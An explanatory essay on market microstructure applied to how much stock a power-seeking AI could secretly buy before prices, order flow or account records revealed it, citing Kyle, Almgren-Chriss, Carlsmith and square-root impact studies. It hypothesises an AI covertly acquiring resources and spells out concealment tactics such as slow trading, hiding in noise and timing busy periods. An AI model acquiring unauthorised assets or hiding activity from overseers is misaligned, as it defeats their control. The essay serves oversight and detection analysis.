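# How Much an AI Could Acquire Before Market Prices Revealed It

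## What prices could reveal about an AI that buys on a large scale

Large purchases raise prices, because an investor who wants more of an asset than others are offering at the current price has to pay more to get it. Anyone watching the market can see the rise. Big funds therefore spread their purchases over days or months, keeping each one small relative to ordinary trading. Economists have measured how purchases affect prices since the early 1980s, mostly because the effect adds to what investors pay. It also matters for the control of advanced AI. Some researchers worry about power-seeking, in which an AI system gains resources or influence that its overseers did not authorise, because these help with almost any goal. If such a system bought assets as carefully as a large fund does, it might acquire a great deal before anyone could tell from the price.

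### One order for 5% of a company

*The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) puts the market value of a typical listed company at about 200 times the value of its shares traded in a day. At that ratio, a company worth $10 billion has $50 million of shares traded daily. A buyer that wants 5% of the company would need $500 million of shares, equal to ten days of total trading in its shares.

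Far less than a day's volume is on offer at any one moment. Most exchanges run an order book, a list of the prices and quantities at which people are willing to trade. Orders waiting in the book are called limit orders. A market order trades against them immediately, and a large market order to buy uses up the cheapest offers and then takes more expensive ones. The book of a large US company typically holds only about 1% of a day's volume, according to *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo, 2008). For the company above, that is $500,000, a thousandth of what the buyer wants. Buyers keep their visible orders small because sellers would raise their prices if they saw a large one. Sellers do the same because a large visible offer is an easy target for informed traders, who know something about the asset's value that the market doesn't.

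So the buyer has to split the purchase. Traders call the whole purchase a metaorder and its pieces child orders. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) gives the example of a trader who wants 100 shares and sends ten orders for 10 shares each. Real metaorders have many more pieces. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that buying 1% of a company takes at least 100 to 1,000 trades, even on the unrealistic assumption that every trade empties the order book. A 5% stake would therefore take at least 500 to 5,000. A metaorder's participation rate (φ) is the buyer's share of all trading in the asset while the metaorder runs. The $500 million purchase takes 100 trading days (about five months) at a participation rate of 10%, and 1,000 trading days (four years) at 1%.

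Price impact is the average price change that accompanies a metaorder, in the direction of the trade. It is an average because the price also moves for reasons unrelated to the buyer. Volatility (σ) measures that other movement as the standard deviation of the asset's daily price change, and 2.5% is typical for a single share. In an example of Bouchaud's, an order for 1% of the day's volume raises the price of such a share by about 0.125%. (Impact grows roughly with the square root of the order's size, so small orders move prices more than simple proportion would suggest.) The signal-to-noise ratio is the buyer's effect divided by the usual random movement over the same period. Here it is one twentieth, which is too small to detect in one day's price.

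There are two accounts of why trades move prices. On one, prices move because some traders have information, so an uninformed trade moves the price only briefly, if at all. On the other, buying pressure moves the price by itself. Capital Fund Management, the Paris investment firm where Bouchaud works, tested this in 2010 and 2011 by placing random trades, and Bouchaud reports that their short-term impact was indistinguishable from that of the firm's deliberate trades. This suggests that an AI with no inside knowledge would still push the price up while it bought, though the experiment does not show how much of the impact would last.

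### Exchanging wealth and gaining it

The buyer exchanges $500 million in cash for shares worth about the same amount, so neither it nor the sellers become richer. If anything, the buyer becomes a little poorer, because its early child orders raise the price of its later ones. If they add 2% to the average price, $500 million buys shares that would have cost about $490 million in an undisturbed market.

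The buyer also can't profit from the price rise it caused. In a simple model by Bouchaud and colleagues, every trade moves the price in proportion to its size, so an investor who buys and then sells again pushes the price back to where it began and loses money on the round trip. A 5% stake does bring votes and perhaps the attention of the company's managers, which is influence that cash in a bank account doesn't provide.

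Even an AI that hid its purchases perfectly would still need $500 million to make them. It could earn, borrow or steal the money, but each of these leaves traces in accounts and contracts even if the purchases don't move prices. An AI that manages other people's portfolios already handles the money and lacks only permission to use it for itself.

### Why an AI might want the shares

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek resources is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a careful version of the argument. He considers systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and are misaligned, meaning that problems with their objectives make them behave in unintended ways. He argues that such systems will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power,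 because it helps with nearly any objective, "almost by definition". He lists money among the resources such systems might seek, and gives getting access to financial resources as an example of what unintended power-seeking might look like. He presents all this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. For instance, an AI that wrongly sends all of a region's electricity to one town might never consider plans that involve gaining power. He also thinks much depends on how hard power is to get, since few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

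In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They showed that when the rewards are shuffled among the states, at least as many shuffles favour keeping more options open as favour keeping fewer. Shutdown closes off every option, so under most reward schemes the agent does better by avoiding it.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks that these theorems show much less than people take from them. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems cover avoiding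 shutdown, but the further claim that agents would gather resources at others' expense is a conjecture in Turner's paper, and Thorstad finds no extended argument for it there. He also doubts that counting shuffled rewards is a good guide to a system whose designers chose the rewards with some care.

Carlsmith can reply that his case never rested on the theorems. His report cites Turner's work only in a footnote, as a formal version of a similar argument, and tries to avoid relying on models of agents that maximise a utility function. That is a fair answer to the 2024 paper, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) also disputes the informal argument. Thorstad argues that the known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal, such as one that collected keys when it should have opened chests, mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions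 and morality far better. He asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This seems weak evidence about hidden purchases, because the question described an obvious horror and the model gave up nothing by refusing, whereas no single step in a long series of small share purchases looks monstrous.

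In his February 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith moves some way towards his critics, conceding that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". Whether an AI with some incentive to seek power would try depends on how likely it is to succeed, what it would have to do along the way, how much it would mind failing, and how good its best legitimate option is. It would also need patience. Many tasks given to AI systems are too short for large-scale acquisition to be worthwhile, though managing a retirement portfolio is one of his examples of a longer one. On this account, an AI that expects its purchases to go unnoticed has more motive to make them, because it has a better chance of success.

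Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals but doubts that it helps much in predicting what an agent will do. Often, an agent's options cannot be ranked by power unless its goals are already known. Prediction is easier for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but a 5% stake in one company falls far short of that. The general argument therefore gives no strong reason to expect this particular purchase. Still, the purchase requires much less than the catastrophic ambition that Thorstad disputes, since an AI need only want more than its overseers allowed. The market's response can be studied without settling the motive, because anonymous child orders look the same whatever the buyer wants the shares for.

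### What an observer could learn

An observer can tell from prices that someone is buying. Detecting that there is one large buyer requires the order flow, which is the sequence of buy and sell orders that reach the market. The observer can identify the buyer only from records.

Prices and orders fluctuate all the time, so identifying a purchase requires a standard of proof. A purchase counts as revealed when a statistical test detects it at a stated false-alarm rate, which is the share of periods without such a buyer in which the test would still go off. If the daily price changes of a share with a volatility of 2.5% followed a bell curve, a one-day rise of 4.1% would set off the test at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A supervisor who ran that test on 3,000 shares would get about 150 false alarms a day. Lowering the rate to 1% would cut them to about 30 but raise the threshold to 5.8%, so the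 test would miss more real buyers. Large price jumps are also more common in practice than a bell curve implies, so the threshold would have to be even higher.

Even a price rise that passes the test gives little information about its cause, because a hundred small investors who bought on the same good news could produce it as easily as one patient buyer.

Order flow carries more information, because a single buyer keeps pushing it in the same direction for a long time. Over n trades, a buyer with participation rate φ adds about φn more purchases than sales. If everyone else bought and sold at random, their imbalance would typically be about √n. The buyer's contribution grows faster than this random imbalance and equals it after 1/φ² trades, which is 100 trades at a participation rate of 10% and 10,000 at 1%.

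Other people's orders are not random, however, because many investors also split metaorders, so purchases tend to follow purchases. In data on the British company Vodafone from around 2000, Bouchaud and colleagues could still detect this persistence after 10,000 trades, or about ten days. It makes a new buyer harder to detect. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) allow for it in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*. They estimate that detection takes about 100 trades for a 10% buyer in a favourable case, and about a million for a 1% buyer where the persistence is strong.

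These thresholds are lenient. They mark the point where the buyer's imbalance equals one standard deviation of the background, and chance alone produces an excess of purchases that large about one time in six. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 100 trades become roughly 540. Large US shares traded a few thousand times a day when Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo wrote, so a buyer that took 10% of the volume for five months could still stand out on the first day. *How efficiency shapes market impact* (2011) similarly estimates that about 20 steps are enough for detection with a threshold of two standard deviations and a high enough participation rate, and that larger metaorders have to be executed more slowly to stay hidden.

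However, Bouchaud and colleagues report that the trading firm CFM has repeatedly looked for signs that the market reacts to its metaorders and has found very little. This may be partly because many metaorders overlap, and an observer who sees only anonymous trades has to work out which of them belong together. Bouchaud and colleagues acknowledge that real detection software could do better than their simple statistic by using the timing and size of orders or the footprints of particular brokers. The lack of visible reaction is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a firm that had spotted a large buyer might prefer to keep that to itself.

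None of these methods reveals the trader's name. On the London Stock Exchange, according to the 2008 review, not even the two parties to a trade learned each other's identity, while the Spanish exchange displayed a code for the member firm behind each order. *Quantitative statistical analysis of order-splitting behaviour of individual trading accounts* (2023) used nine years of account data from the Tokyo exchange to pick out the individual accounts that split their orders. With public data alone, one can estimate only the number of such traders.

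Knowing which account bought an asset does not necessarily identify the beneficial owner, the person or body that ultimately controls the asset, whatever name it is held in. Disclosure rules exist partly to identify the beneficial owners of large stakes. Records can identify the account even when prices and order flow reveal nothing, because a broker has the client's account on file from the first child order, long before any statistical test could detect the buying.

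## What the theory of optimal execution predicts

The detection estimates in the first section assumed a buyer that trades at a constant participation rate. A real buyer can choose when and how fast to trade, and the people who sell to it know this and set their prices accordingly. Economists call the buyer's side of this problem optimal execution. The best-known model of both sides is about a trader with inside information rather than one building a stake, but it shows clearly how one trader can hide among many.

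### Kyle's informed trader

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modeled a market for one asset with three kinds of participant. An informed trader knows what the asset will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, regardless of its value. Market makers set the price and take the other side of everyone else's trades.

In the simplest version, they trade only once. The asset's value v follows a bell curve with mean p0 and variance Σ0, so √Σ0 is the typical size of the informed trader's advantage. The noise traders' combined order u averages zero and has a standard deviation of σu shares. The informed trader sees v but not u, and chooses an order of x shares. The market makers see only the total, x + u. Competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of v given that total, so they earn nothing on average.

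Each side's best choice depends on the other's. Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ dollars for every share of net buying, so that p = p0 + λ(x + u). The noise averages out, so the informed trader expects a profit of (v − p0 − λx)x. Her expected profit is largest when x = (v − p0)/(2λ), which is half the quantity that would push the price to v. Buying more would shrink her margin on every share. Her order is therefore β(v − p0), where β = 1/(2λ) measures how aggressively she trades on what she knows.

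The market makers can work this out too. An excess of purchases might come from information or from noise, and the standard formula for estimating one part of a sum gives λ = βΣ0/(β²Σ0 + σu²). Only one pair of positive numbers satisfies both conditions:

β = σu/√Σ0 and λ = √Σ0/(2σu)

The variance of the informed order is β²Σ0, which equals σu². Her order is thus typically as large as the noise traders' order, and the market makers attribute half of any imbalance to her. After the trade, the variance of v given the price is Σ0/2, so the price reflects half of her private information.

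Suppose the $10 billion company from the first section has 100 million shares at $100 each, of which 500,000 change hands daily. Let √Σ0 be $4 and σu be 100,000 shares. Then λ is $2 per 100,000 shares and β is 25,000 shares per dollar. An informed trader who knows that the shares are worth $104 buys 100,000 of them and expects to pay $102 a share and make $200,000. If the noise traders happen to sell 100,000 shares, the two orders cancel, the price stays at $100 and she makes $400,000. If they buy 100,000, the price goes to $104 and she makes nothing.

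Kyle describes noise trading as "camouflage". With twice as much of it, the informed trader would buy twice as many shares at the same expected price and earn twice as much.

### What changes when trading is continuous

Kyle then divides the day into more and more rounds until trading is continuous. The informed trader buys at a rate proportional to the gap between v and the current price. She responds to a given gap more strongly as the close approaches, and twice as strongly at midday as at the opening. Impact is constant at λ = √Σ0/σu, or $4 per 100,000 shares in the example. It has to be constant because she would exploit any change she could foresee. If impact were going to fall, she could buy heavily beforehand and sell at a profit afterwards. If it were going to rise, she would trade on all her information before it did.

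Her private information reaches the price at a steady rate, and by the close the price equals v. Her expected profit doubles to $400,000, although each share now moves the price twice as far. This is partly because she buys shares at every price on the way up, whereas in a single round she pays the final price for all of them. She can also profit by trading against the noise traders when they push the price away from its correct level. By Kyle's formula, she would expect to make $200,000 this way even if the starting price of $100 were exactly right and she knew it.

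Kyle shows that, to anyone who doesn't know v, the price follows a random walk with constant volatility. Since the price is p0 plus λ times the accumulated order flow, the order flow must also be a random walk, and its variance is the same as that of the noise traders alone. An observer who sees only the total order flow therefore cannot tell whether an informed trader is present, whatever test she uses. (If trading happens in a single round, she could tell after enough repetitions, because the informed trader doubles the variance of the total.) Yet by the close the price has moved exactly to v. The informed trader's orders are small next to the noise, but they consistently push the price toward v, while the noise traders' orders largely cancel out.

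An informed trader's orders can pass for noise only until the news comes out. Anyone who then looks back will find net buying before good news or net selling before bad news, which pure noise would produce only by coincidence. An AI that bought shares without advance knowledge of news would not produce this pattern.

### Trading a fixed quantity by a deadline

Most large orders come from investors who have already decided how much to trade. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, study such a trader, who has no information about where the price is going. They describe a seller, but the mathematics is the same for a buyer.

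Almgren and Chriss divide price impact into two parts. Permanent impact lasts at least until the order is complete. Temporary impact is the extra cost of trading quickly, and it disappears by the next period. If both are proportional to the amount traded, the schedule matters mainly through temporary impact, whose cost grows with the square of the amount traded in each period. Trading equal amounts in every period therefore has the lowest expected cost. But a slow trader is exposed to random price movements for longer, so Almgren and Chriss minimise the expected cost plus a penalty for risk, which is the variance of the cost multiplied by a measure of how much the trader dislikes uncertainty.

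Their example is a sale of one million shares at $50 over five days, in a market that trades five million shares a day. By their formulas, the schedules compare as follows, with costs measured against the opening value of $50 million.

| Schedule | Shares sold on day 1 | Shares sold on day 5 | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 200,000 | 200,000 | $660,000 | $1,040,000 |
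| Best schedule at their chosen risk penalty | 458,000 | 62,000 | $910,000 | $600,000 |
| Everything at once | 1,000,000 | 0 | $2,560,000 | $0 |

The trader trades faster when volatility or her aversion to risk is higher, and more slowly when temporary impact is higher. These three factors determine what Almgren and Chriss call the trade's half-life, the time in which the remaining holding would fall to about 37% of its starting size if there were no deadline. It is about 1.6 days here. Extending the deadline beyond a few half-lives makes little difference, because a risk-averse trader has nearly finished by then.

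The calculation includes no separate penalty for attracting attention. Almgren and Chriss note that other participants adjust their quotes as they begin to detect the volume, and that the trader pays for this through price impact. In this simple setting, trading equal amounts each day minimises temporary cost and also happens to minimise visibility, because both depend on the sum of the squared daily amounts. Visibility here means the strength of the evidence available to an observer who knows the schedule and searches for it in otherwise random order flow. The hurried schedule in the table would stand out about 23% more than equal daily amounts against the random imbalance in other people's orders.

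An AI instructed to keep trading costs low would trade fairly inconspicuously even if it had no wish to hide anything, so an overseer can't treat low price impact as evidence of concealment.

### When the cheapest plan is conspicuous

The cheapest way to buy is no longer the least visible once the model includes the order book. Obizhaeva and Wang (2013), in *Optimal trading strategy and supply/demand dynamics*, object that Almgren and Chriss leave out how the book recovers after a trade. After a large purchase pushes up the lowest price on offer, new sellers arrive, quickly at first because the price is attractive, and the offers gradually return to a normal level. Obizhaeva and Wang call the speed of this recovery resilience and write it as ρ.

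For someone who must buy X0 shares by time T, the cheapest plan starts with a single large purchase of X0/(ρT + 2) shares, where ρ is the rate at which the order book recovers after a trade. This pushes the price up far enough to attract new sellers. The buyer then trades at a steady rate, taking the new offers as they arrive, and finishes with another purchase as large as the first, because the state of the book no longer matters to her. In one example, an order for 100,000 shares must be completed within a day and the book takes about two hours to recover halfway. The first and last trades are then each about 24% of the order.

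The benefit depends heavily on resilience, the speed at which the order book recovers after a trade. Obizhaeva and Wang consider an order 20 times the depth of the book. If the book recovers halfway in 27 minutes, their plan costs 7.41% less than equal purchases. The saving falls to 1.88% if this takes 5.4 minutes and to 0.33% if it takes 0.9 minutes. By their formula, the opening trade shrinks roughly in proportion to the saving, from 8.3% of the order to 0.3%.

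*Insider Trading in Continuous Time* (Back, 1992) showed that in the continuous version of Kyle's model, by contrast, the informed trader never places a large single order. This is because Kyle's market makers draw conclusions from the order flow, and a sudden jump in it would give the trader away. Obizhaeva and Wang's sellers refill the book at a fixed rate regardless of who might be buying, which the two acknowledge is an assumption and not derived from the sellers' own interests. A buyer who cared about secrecy would probably give up the saving from large orders, which is small in a market that recovers within a minute or so.

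### Waiting for busy times

Kyle's model assumes a constant amount of noise trading for the informed trader to hide in. *Insider Trading, Stochastic Liquidity, and Equilibrium Prices* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2016) lets that amount vary at random, and both the informed trader and the market makers can see how busy the market is. In quiet periods the informed trader trades less than she would if the quiet were permanent, because she expects a better opportunity later, and the market makers allow for this when they set prices.

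Price impact at time t is √(Σt/Gt), where Σt is the private information not yet in the price and Gt reflects the noise trading still to come. If noise trading is constant, this gives Kyle's λ. If it varies, impact falls when the market gets busy, which is when the informed trader buys most. Impact also rises over time on average, because otherwise waiting would be too attractive.

In the simplest case, nobody can predict whether noise trading will rise or fall. If it doubles, price impact halves and the informed trader doubles her rate of buying. The two effects cancel, so prices behave exactly as in Kyle's original model. Measured price impact would vary from day to day, but Collin-Dufresne and Fos point out that none of this variation would reflect a change in the amount of private information behind the trades.

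Their simulated example shows that price impact can be a misleading sign of informed trading. Noise trading switches between a busy state and a quiet one. Average price impact was 0.49 in the model's units when the market stayed busy throughout, and 1.74 when it stayed quiet. But the noise traders' total losses, which on average equal the informed trader's profits, were more than four times as large in the busy market (0.078 against 0.017), because the much greater volume of noise trading outweighed the lower cost per unit. A supervisor who looked for informed trading where impact was highest would focus on the quiet market, where these losses were smaller.

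The two economists built this model to explain their finding in *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?* (2012) that standard measures of price impact were lower on days when activist investors were buying. The model accounts for this through the timing of trades alone. Other work suggests that looking at returns over a longer period would not help much to detect informed trading. In *Kyle's Model with Stochastic Liquidity* (2022), Ekren, Mostowski and Žitković found that if the logarithm of the asset's value follows a bell curve, so does its log return over the whole period, whatever the pattern of noise trading.

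When noise trading varies, the cheapest schedule also differs from the least visible one, but choosing between them makes little difference. Suppose impact is inversely proportional to noise trading, as in Kyle's model, and a buyer splits an order between an ordinary day and one with twice the noise. The least visible split puts more of the order on the busy day than the cheapest split does. This raises the impact cost by 8% and makes the order only 5% less visible. A buyer who only minimised cost would therefore already get most of the available concealment.

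### Traders who look for large orders

Market makers try to read the order flow to avoid losses, but other traders also look for large orders to profit from them. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) reviews theories of what these other traders do and whether a large trader should hide from them.

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's (2005) influential account of predatory trading, traders who learn that someone has a large order to complete can trade ahead of it and move the price against it. If the order is to buy, they buy first and later sell to the large buyer at a higher price. According to Schöneborn and Schied (2009), however, traders who learn of an order may instead take the other side of it, depending on how liquid the market is and how many of them know.

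Predatory traders have a financial reason to search for large metaorders, and they do so at their own expense and with better data than the public has. While they buy alongside the AI, they push the price up further than the AI's purchases alone would, which makes the episode easier to see. But an observer who saw only the larger price rise would find it harder to work out how much of it the AI caused.

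Some traders don't know of the order in advance and have to infer it. Yang and Zhu (2020) model fast traders who anticipate other traders' order flow. Kyle's analysis shows why this could be profitable. The informed trader's orders are correlated from one moment to the next, so someone who could observe them better than the market makers can could predict the next ones and compete for the same profit. Barone and Lillo cite evidence that high-frequency traders first trade against a large institutional order, then switch to trading with it once it persists. This gives a large buyer a reason to finish before the switch, or to trade less regularly than the cheapest schedule requires.

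*A continuous-time Kyle model with price-responsive traders* (2026) adds two kinds of traders who infer nothing and simply react to the price. Momentum traders buy after it has risen, and contrarians sell after it has risen. Their reactions change how fast information reaches the price and can either amplify or dampen volatility. Contrarians would offer a buyer more shares, so its purchases would move the price less, while momentum traders would add to the price movement.

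### The case for announcing an order

The analysis so far assumes that a large buyer is better off hiding, but Admati and Pfleiderer (1991) argued that some are better off trading openly. In the one-round example, a buyer with no information who wants 100,000 shares pays an average of $102 each for shares worth an average of $100, so she overpays by $200,000 on average. The market makers charge the extra $2 because they can't rule out that she knows something. If she could convince them that she didn't, they would have no reason to raise the price.

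An announcement in advance can convince them, because it commits the trader to buying slowly and in public. That would be costly for someone whose information will soon be out of date, so most of those who announce have no such information. In Admati and Pfleiderer's main model, announcers pay less and uninformed traders who keep quiet pay more, since the remaining order flow is more likely to come from informed traders. Prices also become more informative. In a second version, speculators pay a fixed cost to enter the market, and an announcement can attract them because they then know they will have someone to trade with. When entry is cheap, though, an announcement can have the opposite effect.

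In principle, announcing a large order could help or hurt the trader, since others may exploit the information, but Barone and Lillo found that announced orders on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid moved prices less than comparable hidden ones. An overseer could therefore reasonably require an AI that manages a portfolio to announce its large orders. If the AI has no special information, this rule might cost its clients little or even save them money, and any large unannounced purchase would be a breach in itself. Barone and Lillo caution that they observed only traders who chose to announce, so their results don't show what would happen if announcements were compulsory.

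### How well the models fit an AI buyer

In Kyle's model, market makers know that an informed trader is in the market but not which way she is trading or how much, so they protect themselves by charging everyone for the risk. An overseer worried about an AI has to work out whether there is a hidden buyer at all. Collin-Dufresne and Fos leave for future work the case where people are unsure whether an informed trader is present. An unsuspected buyer would probably do better than Kyle's informed trader, because market makers who see no danger raise their prices less in response to buying.

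The informed trader has no reason to buy more once the price reaches v, and she sells if noise traders push it higher. In the continuous version of the example, with news worth $4 a share, she ends the day with 100,000 shares on average, or 0.1% of the company. If the news were 100 days away, the noise over that period would have ten times the standard deviation, and she would end up with about one million shares, or 1%. Noise trading can perfectly disguise holdings of roughly this size because she buys about as many shares as the noise traders' typical imbalance.

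The buyer in the first section wants five million shares. At a participation rate of 10%, the order takes 100 days, and the purchases come to five times the standard deviation of the noise over that period. An observer of the order flow who knew how large the noise normally was would have little doubt that something was unusual. At 1%, the order takes 1,000 days and the ratio falls to about 1.6, which chance alone would exceed about one time in 18. The example assumes a high level of noise, which makes the buyer harder to detect. If the 2,500 daily trades of 200 shares each were in random directions, the typical imbalance would be only 10,000 shares a day, a tenth of the figure used here. The larger figure makes some allowance for other investors splitting their orders too.

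A target quantity also changes the pattern of trading. In *Trading constraints in continuous-time Kyle models* (2022), the informed trader must end with a fixed holding. Unlike in Kyle's model, the combined holdings of the informed trader and the noise traders are then positively autocorrelated, meaning that increases tend to follow increases. So having to reach a particular stake is enough to keep a trader's orders from blending in with the noise trades, even if the trader has private information.

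Even a buyer with no view of an asset's value has private information about how much more it intends to buy. *Dynamic Trading* belongs to a line of models, begun by Vayanos (1999), in which traders' private information is about their own desire to buy or sell. Other traders infer this from how fast someone trades, so a buyer in a hurry reveals that it wants to buy a lot and pays a higher price. As a result, everyone trades slowly. These models seem closer than Kyle's to the situation of an AI that wants resources. Their practical conclusion is similar, that buying slowly lowers both the cost and the visibility of a purchase.

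A buyer who wants control is harder to fit into the theory. Collin-Dufresne and Fos note that an activist investor's private information is often their own plan to raise the company's value. Such a buyer resembles Kyle's informed trader, because the shares will be worth more once the plan succeeds. An AI might instead want a company's computers, contracts or staff for purposes that would leave the other shareholders worse off. An AI that cared only about profit would use that knowledge to sell the shares, but one that wanted control would buy them anyway, possibly at prices that no profit-seeking investor would pay. Other investors who thought the shares overpriced would gladly sell, which would hold the price down and give the AI more shares for its money, but the imbalance in the order flow would remain.

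An AI also risks different losses from an ordinary fund. When the market notices the fund, the fund pays a somewhat higher price for the rest of its order. An AI whose overseers discovered an unauthorised purchase might lose the shares, its access to money and perhaps its chance to go on operating. It would therefore accept drawbacks that Almgren and Chriss's trader would refuse, including a much longer wait. But waiting has diminishing returns. If the noise is independent from day to day, a purchase spread over ten times as many days still stands out about a third as much, and the AI must go ten times as long without an audit, replacement by a newer model or a change in its permissions.

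## Measured price impact of large orders

Measured price impact grows roughly with the square root of a metaorder's size, so on average a metaorder twice as large moves the price only about 41% further. The models in the previous section mostly assume that impact is proportional to the amount traded, which would make the price move twice as far.

### The square-root law

Researchers write this relationship as

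I = Yσ√(Q/V)

Here I is the price impact in per cent, σ is the asset's volatility, Q is the size of the metaorder and V is the total volume traded in a day. Y is a constant, usually close to 1, that researchers estimate from data.

The company in the first section has $50 million of shares traded daily. Suppose its volatility is 2.5% and Y is 1. A purchase of $500,000 then raises the share price by 2.5% × √0.01, or 0.25%. The first section's figure of 0.125% for an order of the same size implies a Y of 0.5. A purchase four times as large, $2 million, raises the price by 0.5%. Small orders therefore have large effects for their size. An AI that spread a purchase over 100 similar companies would reduce its impact on each by a factor of only 10.

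The formula has no term for the time an order takes. If it is right, buying the same amount more slowly moves the price just as much, but the effect is harder to see because the price moves more for other reasons over a longer period.

Robert Almgren, whose model of execution appears in the previous section, published an early large measurement with three colleagues in 2005. Using about 700,000 US share orders executed by Citigroup, they estimated that price impact grows with order size to the power 0.6. (An exponent of 0.5 means impact grows with the square root of size, and 1 means it grows in proportion to size.) In *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011), Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues found exponents of 0.5 to 0.6 in nearly 500,000 futures trades by their own firm, CFM. They noted that studies of very different markets, periods and trading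 strategies had all produced values between 0.4 and 0.7.

One explanation of the square-root law depends on the people who would sell at a higher price. Most of them place no order until the price comes close, so their offers are invisible. Few such offers lie just above the current price, because the price often moves through that range and uses them up. The number of offers rises steadily further from the current price. A buyer who pushes the price up by 2% therefore finds about four times as many shares as one who pushes it up by 1%, so price impact grows with the square root of the order's size.

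Zarinelli and colleagues, in *Beyond the square root* (2014), studied almost seven million US orders and found that a logarithm described the relationship between order size and price impact better than a square root, and that the participation rate also mattered. A logarithm flattens out sooner, so if they are right, the square-root law overstates the impact of the largest orders.

### Every account on the Tokyo exchange

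Many of these studies relied on the trades of a single firm, which may not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, avoided this problem by examining every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. (They later retitled the paper *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*.)

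The exchange's records show which virtual server sent each order, but not which trader. Sato and Kanazawa assigned two servers to the same trader if both had handled the same order, for instance if one placed it and the other cancelled it. They treated consecutive market orders by one trader in the same stock and direction as a single metaorder. A buyer's metaorder ended when the trader sold or the market closed for the day. They measured impact using only metaorders that lasted more than 60 seconds.

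A system upgrade in 2015 reshuffled the server codes, so the study analysed the years before and after it separately. This gave 2,299 stock samples, each with more than 100,000 metaorders. The mean exponent was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To check the method, the study simulated prices with an exponent of exactly 0.5 and measured them the same way. The simulation also gave a mean of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so most of the variation between stocks could be sampling error. Across 1,293 active traders, the mean exponent was 0.493. Traders with different strategies moved prices according to the same rule, and there is no obvious reason why an AI's orders would be an exception.

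The constant Y is much less certain. Its mean across the Tokyo stocks was 0.842, but Sato and Kanazawa measured volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. For a random walk this gap averages about 1.6 standard deviations, so their figure corresponds to a Y of roughly 1.3 when volatility is measured in standard deviations. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, obtained 0.69 for Apple shares over 178 trading days, and 0.34 after correcting for bias. A fourfold difference in Y means a sixteenfold difference in how much a buyer can acquire for the same rise in price.

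The Tokyo data also count against two theories that attribute the law to market makers' behaviour. Gabaix and colleagues propose that market makers protect themselves against the risk of holding too many shares. *How efficiency shapes market impact* proposes that they estimate how much of a metaorder is still to come and set fair prices accordingly. Both theories imply that the exponent should vary with how common very large metaorders are in a given stock, but Sato and Kanazawa found no correlation between the two.

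Tóth and colleagues observe that many explanations of this kind require market makers to recognise metaorders while they are under way. The failure of two such theories makes the square-root law poor evidence that market makers do this, though it doesn't prove that metaorders go unnoticed.

### Does the market respond to information or to the trade itself?

In 2025, Kanazawa, Bouchaud and two colleagues used the Tokyo records to study individual child orders and found a "double" square-root law. Once the market has had time to absorb a child order, the order's impact grows with the square root of its size. The impact then fades in proportion to one over the square root of the time elapsed.

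Together these effects produce the law for whole metaorders. Suppose a buyer sends equal child orders at regular intervals, and the impact of each falls to 1/√k of its initial value after k intervals. The remaining impacts of 100 child orders add up to about 19 times the impact of one new order, and those of 400 add up to about 39 times. So four times as many child orders have about twice the impact.

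They also shuffled the traders' identities to create artificial metaorders from unrelated traders' orders. These followed the same square-root law even though no single plan or piece of information lay behind them. The researchers concluded that price impact is essentially mechanical. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) found that prices also fell back after its artificial metaorders in the same way as after real ones, which supports this conclusion.

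The conclusion may be a little too strong. Kyle's market makers also respond alike to informed and uninformed orders, so shuffling the names would make no difference in his model. But his model can't easily explain why price impact grows with the square root of order size.

If artificial metaorders made by shuffling also follow the square-root law, a supervisor who groups anonymous trades and finds the same pattern has not shown that they came from a single buyer. Vasaikar had no account data and reconstructed Apple metaorders by grouping anonymous trades. His tests show that the direction and sequence of the trades matter, but they can't show that each group came from one investor.

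*The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports no consensus among the many theories about what causes the square-root law. In the simulated market of *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026), the law broke down if traders stopped splitting their orders or if new offers stopped replacing those already taken, while other changes had much less effect. Bonart has proposed that the law follows from the randomness of prices alone, since the typical distance covered by a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this argument does not explain why buying raises the price. A random walk goes down as often as up, so its average movement is zero.

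### Announced and unannounced orders

All of these measurements concern traders who kept their plans private. The cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid allows a comparison because its customers can choose to publish an order before it starts. The exchange then divides the order into child orders and executes one every 30 seconds for between five minutes and 24 hours. Anyone can see the order's direction, total size and planned duration.

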